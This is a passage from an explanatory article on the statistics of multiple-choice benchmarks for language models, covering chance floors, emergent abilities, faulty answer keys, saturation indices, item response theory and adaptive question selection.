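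BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, has a more uneven answer key. Its chance level is 50%, but about 62% of the correct answers are "yes". The useful floor on such a test is the share of the most common answer. OLMo-1B scored 37.9% in the lettered format, almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "no". Pythia-6.7B scored 64.0%, which is well above chance but close to what a model would get by always answering "yes".

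Attractive wrong options explain some scores below chance, such as Pythia-1B's 20.2% on OpenBookQA, which rises to 40.4% with PMI scoring. TruthfulQA deliberately includes such options by using questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong, and no size of GPT-3 beat random guessing on it.

The floor rises when a tester tries several prompts and reports the best result. If a model guesses at random on 100 four-option questions, its score has a standard error of 4.3 points. The best of ten independent attempts will be about 1.5 standard errors above the 25% expected from chance, or nearly 32%. With 1,000 questions, it will be about 27%. A reported best score of 30% on a short test may be no better than guessing. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the score on another.

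### Are sudden rises above chance real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to sudden rises in performance. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a multiple-choice test of such an ability, scores stay near chance as models get larger, then rise steeply.

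Wei and colleagues used MMLU as one of their examples. In three model families, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, models trained with up to about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. They suggested that answering knowledge questions across many subjects might require a model above this threshold.

The cloze results count against that suggestion. Pythia-1B has about a billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, well below the threshold. It scores 26.5% on MMLU with letters but 31.1% in the cloze format and 32.3% with PMI. Some of the knowledge was probably present below the threshold, before the lettered score could measure it.

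*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) raises a more general objection, that a model's predictions may improve smoothly while the metric turns the improvement into a jump. If a task requires five correct tokens in a row, and the probability of each rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 59%. Multiple-choice accuracy has a sharper threshold. On a two-option question, a model scores 0 if it gives the correct option a probability of 0.49, and 1 if it gives it 0.51.

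Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of them appeared under just two metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match with a reference text. For Google's LaMDA models, they replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps in performance disappeared.

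They also blamed short tests, which can make small models look completely unable to do a task, and a shortage of large models to test. That shortage affects the GPT-3 results on MMLU. The 13-billion-parameter model scored at chance and the 175-billion-parameter model scored well above it, but there was no version in between, so the data cannot show whether the rise was sudden.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' predictions of the correct answer improved while their accuracy stayed near the floor. They accepted that accuracy can hide progress, but did not think this explained why accuracy rises when it does.

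Even if each question has a threshold, the total score jumps only when models cross it on many questions at about the same point. Questions differ in difficulty, so models should cross the threshold on some questions earlier than on others, and the average should rise gradually. Cloze scores on ARC-Challenge roughly follow this pattern, ranging from 31% to 69% over the 15 OLMES models.

Learning the lettered format can have this effect, because it lets a model start answering many questions correctly at about the same time. The choice of metric is unlikely to explain the effect, since the lettered and cloze scores of OLMo-7B-0424 both use accuracy on the same questions, but only the lettered score stayed at chance for the first 400 billion tokens. When that score rose, the model had learned a new skill, using the lettered format, which is not the skill MMLU is meant to measure.

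In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) qualified the earlier argument. They followed five model families through each step from probabilities to accuracy on twelve multiple-choice tests. For about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions, the probability of the correct option's text on its own had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When they divided that probability by the total probability of all the options, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation that strong. The correlation was weaker still for accuracy.

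Multiple-choice results are hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. If a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2, it gets the question right. If it puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option, it gets the question wrong, so the probability of the correct option isn't enough to predict the result. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, and neither does using the Brier score, which also depends on the wrong options. A continuous metric may therefore not be enough to make multiple-choice results predictable. Measures that use only the correct answer's text, such as bits-per-byte, avoid the problem.

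Other researchers have found sudden changes even with continuous metrics. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), relate abilities to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They found that an ability appears once the loss has fallen to a certain point, whichever kind of metric they used.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) disputes both positions. Most comparisons across model sizes use one training run per size. The researchers repeated training with different random starting values, using small models and partly reset language models because full runs would have cost too much. On multiple-choice questions, some series of models improved steadily with size and others jumped, even with the same data and settings. They conclude that a larger model may simply be more likely to learn a skill. If so, a jump in one series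 can be partly luck, and the average over many runs could rise smoothly.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links abrupt gains to attention heads, the components of a model that determine which earlier words it uses. By altering a few heads, the researchers could make an ability appear earlier than it would have in normal training. This is stronger evidence than a curve of scores because it comes from an intervention. Abrupt gains are also consistent with smooth overall progress, since many small jumps at different times add up to a gradual rise.

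By late 2026, the dispute had narrowed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats metrics, the finite size of models and new internal mechanisms as separate sources of apparent jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which jumps in test scores come from real changes inside the model.

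## What limits scores at the top, and when has a test stopped separating the best models?

One of MMLU's high-school mathematics questions describes a curve "given parametrically by the equations", but the equations are missing. Without them, even a perfect mathematician would have to guess among the four options, π/2, π, 2 + π and 2π. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) gives this as an example of a question that can't be fixed by correcting the answer key.

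Such questions keep the highest attainable score below 100%. How far below depends on what is wrong with them. If the key is wrong, a model that knows the subject loses the mark every time. If two options are equally defensible, it will match the key about half the time. If a share e of the questions is faulty and a perfectly able model matches the key on a share m of those, its expected score is

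1 − e(1 − m)

Suppose a 100-question test has four questions with wrong answer keys and four with two defensible options. A perfect model would get the 92 sound questions right and match the key on about two of the ambiguous ones, so the ceiling is about 94%.

### How many questions are faulty?

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key gave that option. An econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that appeared nowhere. In some college chemistry questions, part of the question had become option A, and the original option D was lost. Professional law questions were based on US law without any mention of it.

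More than 9% of the 5,700 questions in MMLU-Redux, a sample of MMLU, were faulty. The estimate for the whole test is lower, at 6.49%, because MMLU's subjects differ in size. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct.

A model that answered every error-free MMLU question correctly and got no credit on the faulty ones would score about 93.5%. Claude Fable 5.1 already averages slightly more than that, 94.0%, on the translated Global MMLU, although the translators may have corrected some of the errors.

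Gema and colleagues also report that the errors affect rankings. When they counted only the questions without errors, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place in virology to first. But only about 43 questions remained, and the ten models in their comparison got between 37 and 40 of them right. One correct answer separated first place from fifth, so the new ranking is no more trustworthy than the old one.

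Vendrow and colleagues re-labelled parts of 15 older benchmarks to produce "platinum" versions, on which a score of 100% should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected the answer if only the key was wrong and removed the question if it was badly worded. The table shows five of the tests. In TabFact, models judge whether a statement about a table is true, and in Winograd they choose which of two things a pronoun refers to. SVAMP and GSM8K are school mathematics tests without answer options.

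| Test | Questions checked | Removed | Answer corrected | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Winograd | 200 | 5 | 0 | 2.5% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 9.0% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 10.0% |
| TabFact | 200 | 27 | 3 | 15.0% |

These rates are minimums, because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models happen to match the key. (The paper's introduction gives 5% for GSM8K, but its own counts come to 9%.)

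The GSM8K result also shows that a test's ceiling can be higher than 100% minus its error rate. The best models of the time scored about 95% on GSM8K. If 9% of its questions are faulty, those models must have matched the key on at least four in nine of the faulty ones. A model can often give the intended answer even when the question is carelessly written.

### Audits of harder tests

GPQA Diamond contains 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two experts besides the author had to answer each question correctly for it to be included, which should have removed many wrong answer keys. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions for research on AI oversight, experts reviewed all 198 questions and marked seven as unreliable because they disagreed with the questions' authors. This implies a ceiling of about 96.5%. The online directory LabIndex cites an estimate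 by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, which would lower the ceiling to about 92% for a model that never matched an invalid key.

Statistical screening can suggest which questions to check, but it cannot settle whether the key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a model that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' properties together, and flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. Typically, weak models answered these almost at random, while strong ones converged on the same "wrong" option. That could mean the key is wrong or the question contains a good trap, which GPQA's question writers were trying to set. The paper treats the GPQA keys as correct. Screening worked well in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), where people confirmed serious flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions.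 Some of these had a sound key, but the marking program rejected correct answers because of their format.

Error rates are much higher in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Only some of the questions are multiple-choice, so these error rates are only partly evidence about multiple-choice tests. FutureHouse, a research organization, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

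In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. They set aside questions for ambiguity as well as for error, so these counts do not imply that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If the other questions contributed little to the gain, roughly a quarter of the exam had such an error, which is close to FutureHouse's figure.

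Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the team used models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions were sound and how to repair the others. Experts made the final decisions, but any tendency to favour those answers would raise the models' scores.

An audit for *From Small to Large* (2026), which tested twelve models on medical exam questions, suggests that wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions harm a test in different ways. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 answer keys without seeing the models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined every objection.

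On 94 questions, at least eight of the twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and no model chose the key's answer. The reviewer upheld the objection to 59 of them (63%). On another 445 questions, the four best models disagreed. The reviewer upheld objections to 60 of these (13%), and judged that 39 were ambiguous and 4 had a wrong key. Wrong keys therefore mostly lower every model's score together, while ambiguous questions make the models harder to tell apart. The reviewer was an AI model, however, and may share the mistakes of the models it was indirectly checking.

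### How high are the best scores now?

The table gives the three highest results on each leaderboard.

| Test | Tester | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Artificial Analysis | GPT-6 Astra, extra-high setting | 96.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Artificial Analysis | GPT-6 Astra, maximum setting | 96.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Artificial Analysis | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Vals AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.45% |
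| GPQA Diamond | Vals AI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.20% |
| GPQA Diamond | Vals AI | Grok 4.6 | 94.70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, high setting | 89.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, low setting | 89.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis | Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% |

The first three scores come from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, the next three from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page of September 1, 2026, and the last three from Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* page.

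The MMLU-Pro leaders all date from late 2025, and newer models would probably score at least as high. Testers tend to stop running a test once it no longer separates the best models, so its leaderboard goes out of date. Vals AI has archived GPQA Diamond for this reason. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced MMLU-Pro and two other saturated tests in its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. The nine tests now listed for the index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* do not include GPQA Diamond either.

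If we treat their scores as independent, two models that score near 96% on 198 questions must differ by about 3.9 points for the difference to be significant. All six GPQA Diamond scores in the table lie within 1.6 points. The choice of tester matters about as much as the choice of model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95.45% at Vals AI but 94.1% in the June 2026 results from Artificial Analysis that LabIndex quotes.

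### What does a score above the estimated ceiling suggest?

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, which is less than half a question below the 96.5% ceiling implied by the seven unreliable questions and well above the 92% ceiling implied by Epoch AI's estimate. One possibility is that the estimate is wrong and most of the suspect questions are sound.

The model may also match the answer key on faulty questions. Suppose that 16 of the 198 questions are invalid and Astra answers the other 182 correctly. To reach 96.3%, it must match the key on about nine of the 16. Blind guessing would match that many less than 1% of the time. But if each faulty question has two defensible options, choosing between them at random would match the key on about eight, so Astra's score would not be surprising.

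A third explanation is that the model saw the questions and their answers in training. Gema and colleagues raise this possibility for MMLU's professional law and formal logic questions, because models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. The law result could also occur without such exposure, because a model that assumes US law can match the answer key even when a question is faulty because it names no jurisdiction.

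The total score can't show which of these explanations is right, but answers to individual questions can help. If a model repeatedly picks the answer given in the key when experts have shown that answer to be wrong, it has probably memorised the key, especially if its own reasoning leads to a different option. Matching the key on an ambiguous question is much weaker evidence of memorisation.

### Measuring saturation

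Whether a test still separates the best models depends on how far apart their scores are, which the highest score alone cannot show. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., ICML 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. In both cases the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, but on a stagnated benchmark they are still well below the ceiling, so the benchmark may separate better models later. A saturated benchmark has little room left to do so.

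To measure saturation, they take the five best models on a benchmark's public leaderboard. Let s₁ be the highest of the five scores, s₅ the lowest and n the number of questions. They first estimate the standard error of the difference between the two:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

This would be the usual formula for two independent scores if the last term were n instead of √n. The researchers discount the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to dominate. They then divide the gap between the scores by this error and convert the result to a saturation index between 0 and 1:

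R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

If the five models score the same, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation moderate from an index of 0.3, high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 93% on a 198-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. The two variance terms, 0.0651 and 0.09, add up to 0.1551. Dividing that sum by the square root of 198, about 14.1, and taking the square root of the result gives an SE of 0.105. R is the score gap of 0.03 divided by SE, or 0.29. The index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. If we divide the sum by 198 instead of 14.1, SE falls to 0.028, R rises to 1.07 and the index is 0.32, near the bottom of the moderate range.

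The category can therefore depend on the discount as much as on the scores. Without the discount, only 18% of the benchmarks studied stayed in the same category, although their order changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92). Some discount can be justified, because leaderboard scores also vary with the prompt and the tester, and this variation does not shrink as a test gets longer, but there is no particular reason to use the square root.

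Whether to use the discount no longer matters much for GPQA Diamond. The formula gives Vals AI's top three scores an index of 0.99 with the discount and 0.89 without it.

### Do larger tests really saturate less?

Of the 60 text-based benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. This count includes stagnated benchmarks because the formula doesn't account for how far scores are from the ceiling. For example, LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of tasks, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. Removing the discount would lower every index, so the count would be smaller.

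Akhtar and colleagues fitted a regression to find which benchmark properties are associated with a high saturation index. Age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. Older tests were more saturated, as were tests with fewer questions. They recommend larger tests, among other measures.

However, the result for test size follows partly from how the index is defined. In the next table, the scores stay at 93% and 90%, and only the number of questions changes.

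| Questions | Index with the discount | Index without it |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.003 |
| 12,000 | 0.53 | below 0.001 |

With the same scores, a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro would count as only moderately saturated, while one the size of GPQA Diamond would be near the top of the scale. The regression would therefore show larger tests saturating less even if size had no effect on how closely the models' scores cluster.

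Using more questions is still sound advice, because a longer test can detect smaller differences. But this follows from the formula for the standard error, and the 60 benchmarks add little evidence for it. To learn whether the best models' scores spread out more on larger tests, researchers would have to compare the raw gap, s₁ − s₅, with the number of questions.

### Which design features mattered?

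Age is not part of the index, so its effect does not have this problem, but the effect is modest. Among benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. Popularity, measured by citation counts, seemed to matter at first but had no significant association with saturation after adjusting for age.

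Age also complicates several other comparisons. The 16 multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than the 44 English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than those without, but about 21 months older. People have also had more time to find faults in older tests.

The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options were about as saturated as the 31 with open-ended answers, and the two groups were of similar age. So replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones may not keep a test useful for longer. Whether the questions followed a template also made no significant difference to saturation.

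Akhtar and colleagues also reject the idea that keeping test questions private delays saturation, but their sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to show much either way. If private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the whole sample, 48%, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. Even finding no saturated private benchmarks would therefore not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

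Expert curation was the only design choice that seemed to help. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. The researchers gave the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI as an example that had not saturated, but such examples quickly go out of date. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

### Mastery or lost resolution?

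Models can cluster at the top of a test because they have mastered the task, or because the test is too short or too faulty to reveal their remaining differences. Akhtar and colleagues regard only the second case as a problem. Saturation is good news if the test measures a well-defined skill and every leading model has it.

Cleaning the answer key helps to separate models' real mistakes from faults in the test. When Vendrow and colleagues did this for 15 tests in early 2025, they found that on most of them, more than half of the models' apparent errors were faults in the test. But some errors were genuine, and on most tests no model reached 100% even after the cleaning. One Winograd question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" meant the pen rather than the coffee. Developers had largely stopped using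 such tests because they assumed the remaining errors were label noise, so they had little reason to look for these failures.

A short test may be unable to separate the best models even if its answer key has no errors. Suppose that GPQA Diamond has 191 sound questions, and that one model gets 1% of them wrong and another gets 3% wrong. That is about two mistakes against six. Even if the second model misses both of the questions that the first one misses, only four questions separate them, and an exact paired test needs at least six to find a significant difference. GPQA Diamond can show whether the best models can answer graduate-level science questions, but it can't show which of them makes fewer mistakes.

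### What can a saturated test say about risk?

Developers also test models for knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance in biology or cybersecurity. If recent models all score close to the ceiling on a multiple-choice test of such knowledge and have not memorised the answers, they probably know the facts in the test. A developer can then no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks them.

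The test cannot show whether the newest model is more dangerous than the last, since both have the same score. It also does not show that a model could guide someone through the practical work, because recognising the right option among four is easier than planning a procedure and finding out why it failed. A low score can be more informative, because it suggests that the model lacks some of the knowledge, provided that the question format did not lower the score.

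OpenAI met a similar problem with ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test that isn't multiple-choice. It measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test clearly separated these two models, so it was not yet saturated in Akhtar and colleagues' sense, although OpenAI's announcement calls it saturated. But it could not show how far Astra's abilities extended beyond the test, or whether the next model is better.

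Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3% on ExploitGym, a harder test that still had plenty of headroom. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra's exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the results, so it added two new benchmarks, one of which used vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

Regulators may find it harder to replace a test that has stopped working. In slides on the ICML study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in AI governance often cannot keep up with how quickly tests saturate. They consider saturation most harmful on tests with known faults, because people may wrongly believe that a question about a model's abilities is settled. Errors in an answer key can also put a safety threshold out of reach. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards once a model scores 95% on a test of hazardous knowledge. If errors in the key limit even a perfect model to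 92%, the rule will never take effect.

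## Which questions tell strong models from weak ones?

A saturated test can still contain some questions that separate the best models. Suppose ten models take a test. A question that all ten answer correctly separates none of them, one that nine answer correctly separates 9 of the 45 possible pairs, and one that five answer correctly separates 25. The simplest statistic for a question is the share of models that answer it correctly, and a question separates the most pairs when that share is near one half.

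The share of models that answer a question correctly does not show whether the stronger models are the ones that get it right. If a quarter of all models answer a four-option question correctly, the best quarter may know the answer, or every model may be guessing. Researchers can distinguish these cases with the item-total correlation, which is the correlation across models between the result on one question (1 if correct, 0 if not) and the total score. It is clearly positive in the first case and close to zero in the second. The total includes the question itself, which raises the correlation slightly on a short test. To avoid this, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses each model's accuracy on the remaining questions instead.

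*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives a reason to expect each question to correlate positively with the total score. People who report only the total assume that it captures everything the test can show about a model's ability. If so, all the questions measure a single ability, and a more able model is more likely to answer each one correctly. No two questions can then covary negatively, so each question must correlate positively with the total. A question that correlates negatively with the total violates this assumption.

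### What a negative correlation usually means

A negative correlation means that weak models do better on the question than strong ones. The usual reason is a fault in the question or its marking. If the answer key is wrong, strong models are marked wrong for correct answers, while weak models sometimes match the key by luck. In one question from ThaiExam, a set of Thai school and professional exams, models must count the nouns in a passage. There are seven, but seven is not among the options. It appears as three, probably because the software that read the scanned page confused the two similar Thai numerals.

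*Auditing LLM Benchmarks* tested how well such signals find wrong keys, using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. Of the 100 questions with the lowest correlations, 98% had a wrong key, as did 88% of the lowest 200. The paper's own method compares two explanations of each question's results, that the strongest models would always match the key or that they never would. Of the 200 questions this method ranked as most suspect, 95% had a wrong key, but it did no better than correlations on the top 100. Both methods may look better than they are, because a question gets a low correlation when strong models' answers differ from its key, and the paper used other strong models to judge whether the key was wrong.

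A low correlation does not always indicate a fault. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, analysed MMLU results for more than 6,500 entries on two public leaderboards. For 121 of the 270 questions in high-school mathematics, the estimated chance of a correct answer did not rise with a model's ability. Vendrow and colleagues checked the same subject and found only two faulty questions, so most of the 121 were probably just too hard for the models. A question's statistics depend on which models are tested, and a sound question can look useless if all of them are at the floor.

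### A model of ability and difficulty

Item response theory estimates the abilities of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together, from right and wrong answers. In its three-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

Here t is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination a determines how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. The guessing parameter c is that probability for a very weak model. It equals the chance level if the model guesses blindly, but tempting wrong options can lower it and implausible ones can raise it.

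On a four-option question with c = 0.25, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. If a = 2, the chance is 34% for a model one unit below the difficulty and 91% for a model one unit above. If a = 0.5, the chances are 53% and 72%, so the question separates the two models much less well.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Researchers usually set the average ability of the models in their data to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so abilities from separate analyses are not directly comparable. Many researchers use simpler versions. The two-parameter model sets c to 0, and the one-parameter model also gives every question the same discrimination. A four-parameter version adds an upper limit below 100%, for questions that even the strongest models often get wrong.

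Estimated ability can rank models differently than accuracy does. In the two-parameter model, each correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination, so if all models answer the same questions, a hard question counts no more than an easy one with the same discrimination. Takayama and Shimizu found that models with similar average results in one MMLU subject could have different estimated abilities, partly depending on their family. Models derived from Mistral formed a separate band. Weighting each question by its discrimination nearly merged the bands.

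Right-or-wrong results also leave out which wrong option a model chose, which Wang, Wu and colleagues take into account in *MetaEval*. They define a question's discrimination as how much more attractive the correct option is to a model that knows the answer than to one that doesn't. Using data from 213 models, they estimated MMLU-Pro scores from about 300 questions (2.5% of the total), with an average error of 1.2%.

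### How much information does a question provide?

The information in a question measures how precisely it helps to locate a model's ability. For the three-parameter model, it is

I = a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P)

When ability equals difficulty, P is (1 + c)/2 and the formula reduces to

I = 0.25a² × (1 − c)/(1 + c)

The table applies this to tests with different numbers of options, assuming that c equals the chance level.

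| Format | c | Information at t = b | Questions needed to match 100 without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guessing | 0 | 0.25a² | 100 |
| Ten options | 0.10 | 0.20a² | 122 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.15a² | 167 |
| Two options | 0.50 | 0.083a² | 300 |

Guessing removes the largest share of a question's information when the question is too hard for the model. With a = 1, a four-option question still provides 73% of the information it would provide without guessing if the model is two units above the question's difficulty, since a strong model's wrong answers remain informative. The share drops to 26% if the model is two units below, because most of its correct answers are luck.

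### The floor and the ceiling as ends of a range

The information in a test is the sum of the information in its questions, if a model's results on them are independent for a given ability. The standard error of the estimated ability is about 1 divided by the square root of this sum. The table compares two tests of 100 four-option questions, all with a = 1 and c = 0.25. Every question in the narrow test has difficulty 0, while the wide test has 20 questions at each difficulty of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4.

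| Model's ability | Expected score, narrow test | Standard error of ability, narrow test | Standard error of ability, wide test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 26.3% | 3.3 | 0.53 |
| −2 | 33.9% | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 62.5% | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 91.1% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 98.7% | 0.87 | 0.46 |

The narrow test measures ability well between about −2 and 3. Two models with abilities of 0 and 1 have expected scores of 62.5% and 79.8%, so the test separates them easily. Two models at −4 and −3 are just as far apart in ability, but their expected scores are 26.3% and 28.6%. These two are at the floor of the test, and models far above its difficulty are at the ceiling. Precision falls faster at the floor because of guessing.

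The wide test covers all five abilities but is less precise in the middle, so test designers have to choose between precision and range. Removing easy questions moves the range upwards rather than widening it. Adaptive testing partly avoids the choice between precision and range by giving each model different questions.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from computerised school and university exams. They fitted a two-parameter statistical model to the results of 102 language models on each of six tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. Every new language model starts with the same question. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the language model's ability and picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability. A correct answer usually leads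 to a harder question and a wrong one to an easier question. Raw accuracy is then a poor measure of ability, because a strong model and a weak one can both get about half of their questions right.

They tried this on 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six models that were not used in the fit. The table gives the average results.

| Measure | Questions per test | Rank distance | Total variation | Agreement with training order |
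|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random questions | 50 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 0.62 |
| Ability, random questions | 50 | 11.1 | 15.7 | 0.69 |
| Ability, adaptive questions | 50 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy, full test | All | 9.1 | 23.8 | 0.85 |

Rank distance measures validity, the extent to which a result on one test predicts the result on another test of the same skill. It is the average number of places between a model's ranks on the two tests, so lower is better. Using ability instead of accuracy brings most of the improvement in rank distance. Total variation adds up the sizes of the changes in score from one checkpoint to the next and divides the sum by the net change over the whole run. A steady rise gives a value of about 1, and noise makes it larger. Most of the improvement in this measure comes from choosing the questions adaptively.

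The average exaggerates the reduction in noise. Total variation is 23.8 for accuracy on the full tests but 10.2 for accuracy on 500 random questions, although longer tests should be less noisy. This is probably because the net change is close to zero for a model that stays near chance, and dividing by it produces huge values. On HellaSwag, where models improve clearly during training, adaptive selection with 100 questions still cut total variation substantially, from 3.8 to 2.0.

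The last column shows how closely the order of the scores matches that of the checkpoints. Hofmann and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of saturation. Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated without a clear upward trend, while the adaptive estimate from the same number of questions kept rising. Over the whole run, this agreement was 0.91 with random questions and 0.99 with adaptive ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that the last part of training had not improved the skill HellaSwag tests.

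Adaptive selection also avoids most faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. Random selections of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 questions known to be mislabelled, compared with 0.01 in adaptive selections. Adaptive selection can also shorten tests. When the researchers stopped each HellaSwag test as soon as the estimate was precise enough to separate neighbouring models on a leaderboard, the test took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

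But a program can only choose from the questions a test contains. With 100 questions from MMLU, agreement with the training order rose from 0.51 to only 0.67, the lowest adaptive result on any of the six tests. Questions that none of the 102 models could answer also all receive about the same difficulty estimate. A much stronger new model would quickly reach these questions, and the program could not rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the statistical model regularly with newer results.

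### Are the hardest questions hard enough?

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. Its method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate the models' abilities and another to estimate four parameters for each question. The difficulty of the hardest questions rarely exceeded 1.0, while the estimated ability of strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 was well above 3.0. If these estimates are right, the benchmarks had few questions at the level of the best models even then, and those models are now far behind the best.

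The size of the gap is doubtful, however, because PSN-IRT estimated each question's four parameters from only 12 right-or-wrong answers, one from each model. With so few, it is hard to tell whether strong models miss a question because it is difficult or because it is faulty. PSN-IRT placed GPQA Diamond second from last for "feasibility", the highest success rate an extremely able model could reach, and the paper attributes low feasibility mainly to poorly designed questions. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% on this test suggests that most of the questions were answerable but too hard for the 12 models, so PSN-IRT probably underestimated their difficulty.

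Zhou and colleagues' results also show that high discrimination is not enough for a question to separate strong models. They ranked models by their scores on different sets of questions and compared each ranking with human ratings of the models' answers. Judging by their figures, the full set of questions ranked 8 of the 21 pairs among seven strong models differently from the ratings. A set of 1,000 questions chosen for their information ranked only one pair differently. When they instead chose the 1,000 questions with the highest discrimination, the strong models' scores were almost identical.

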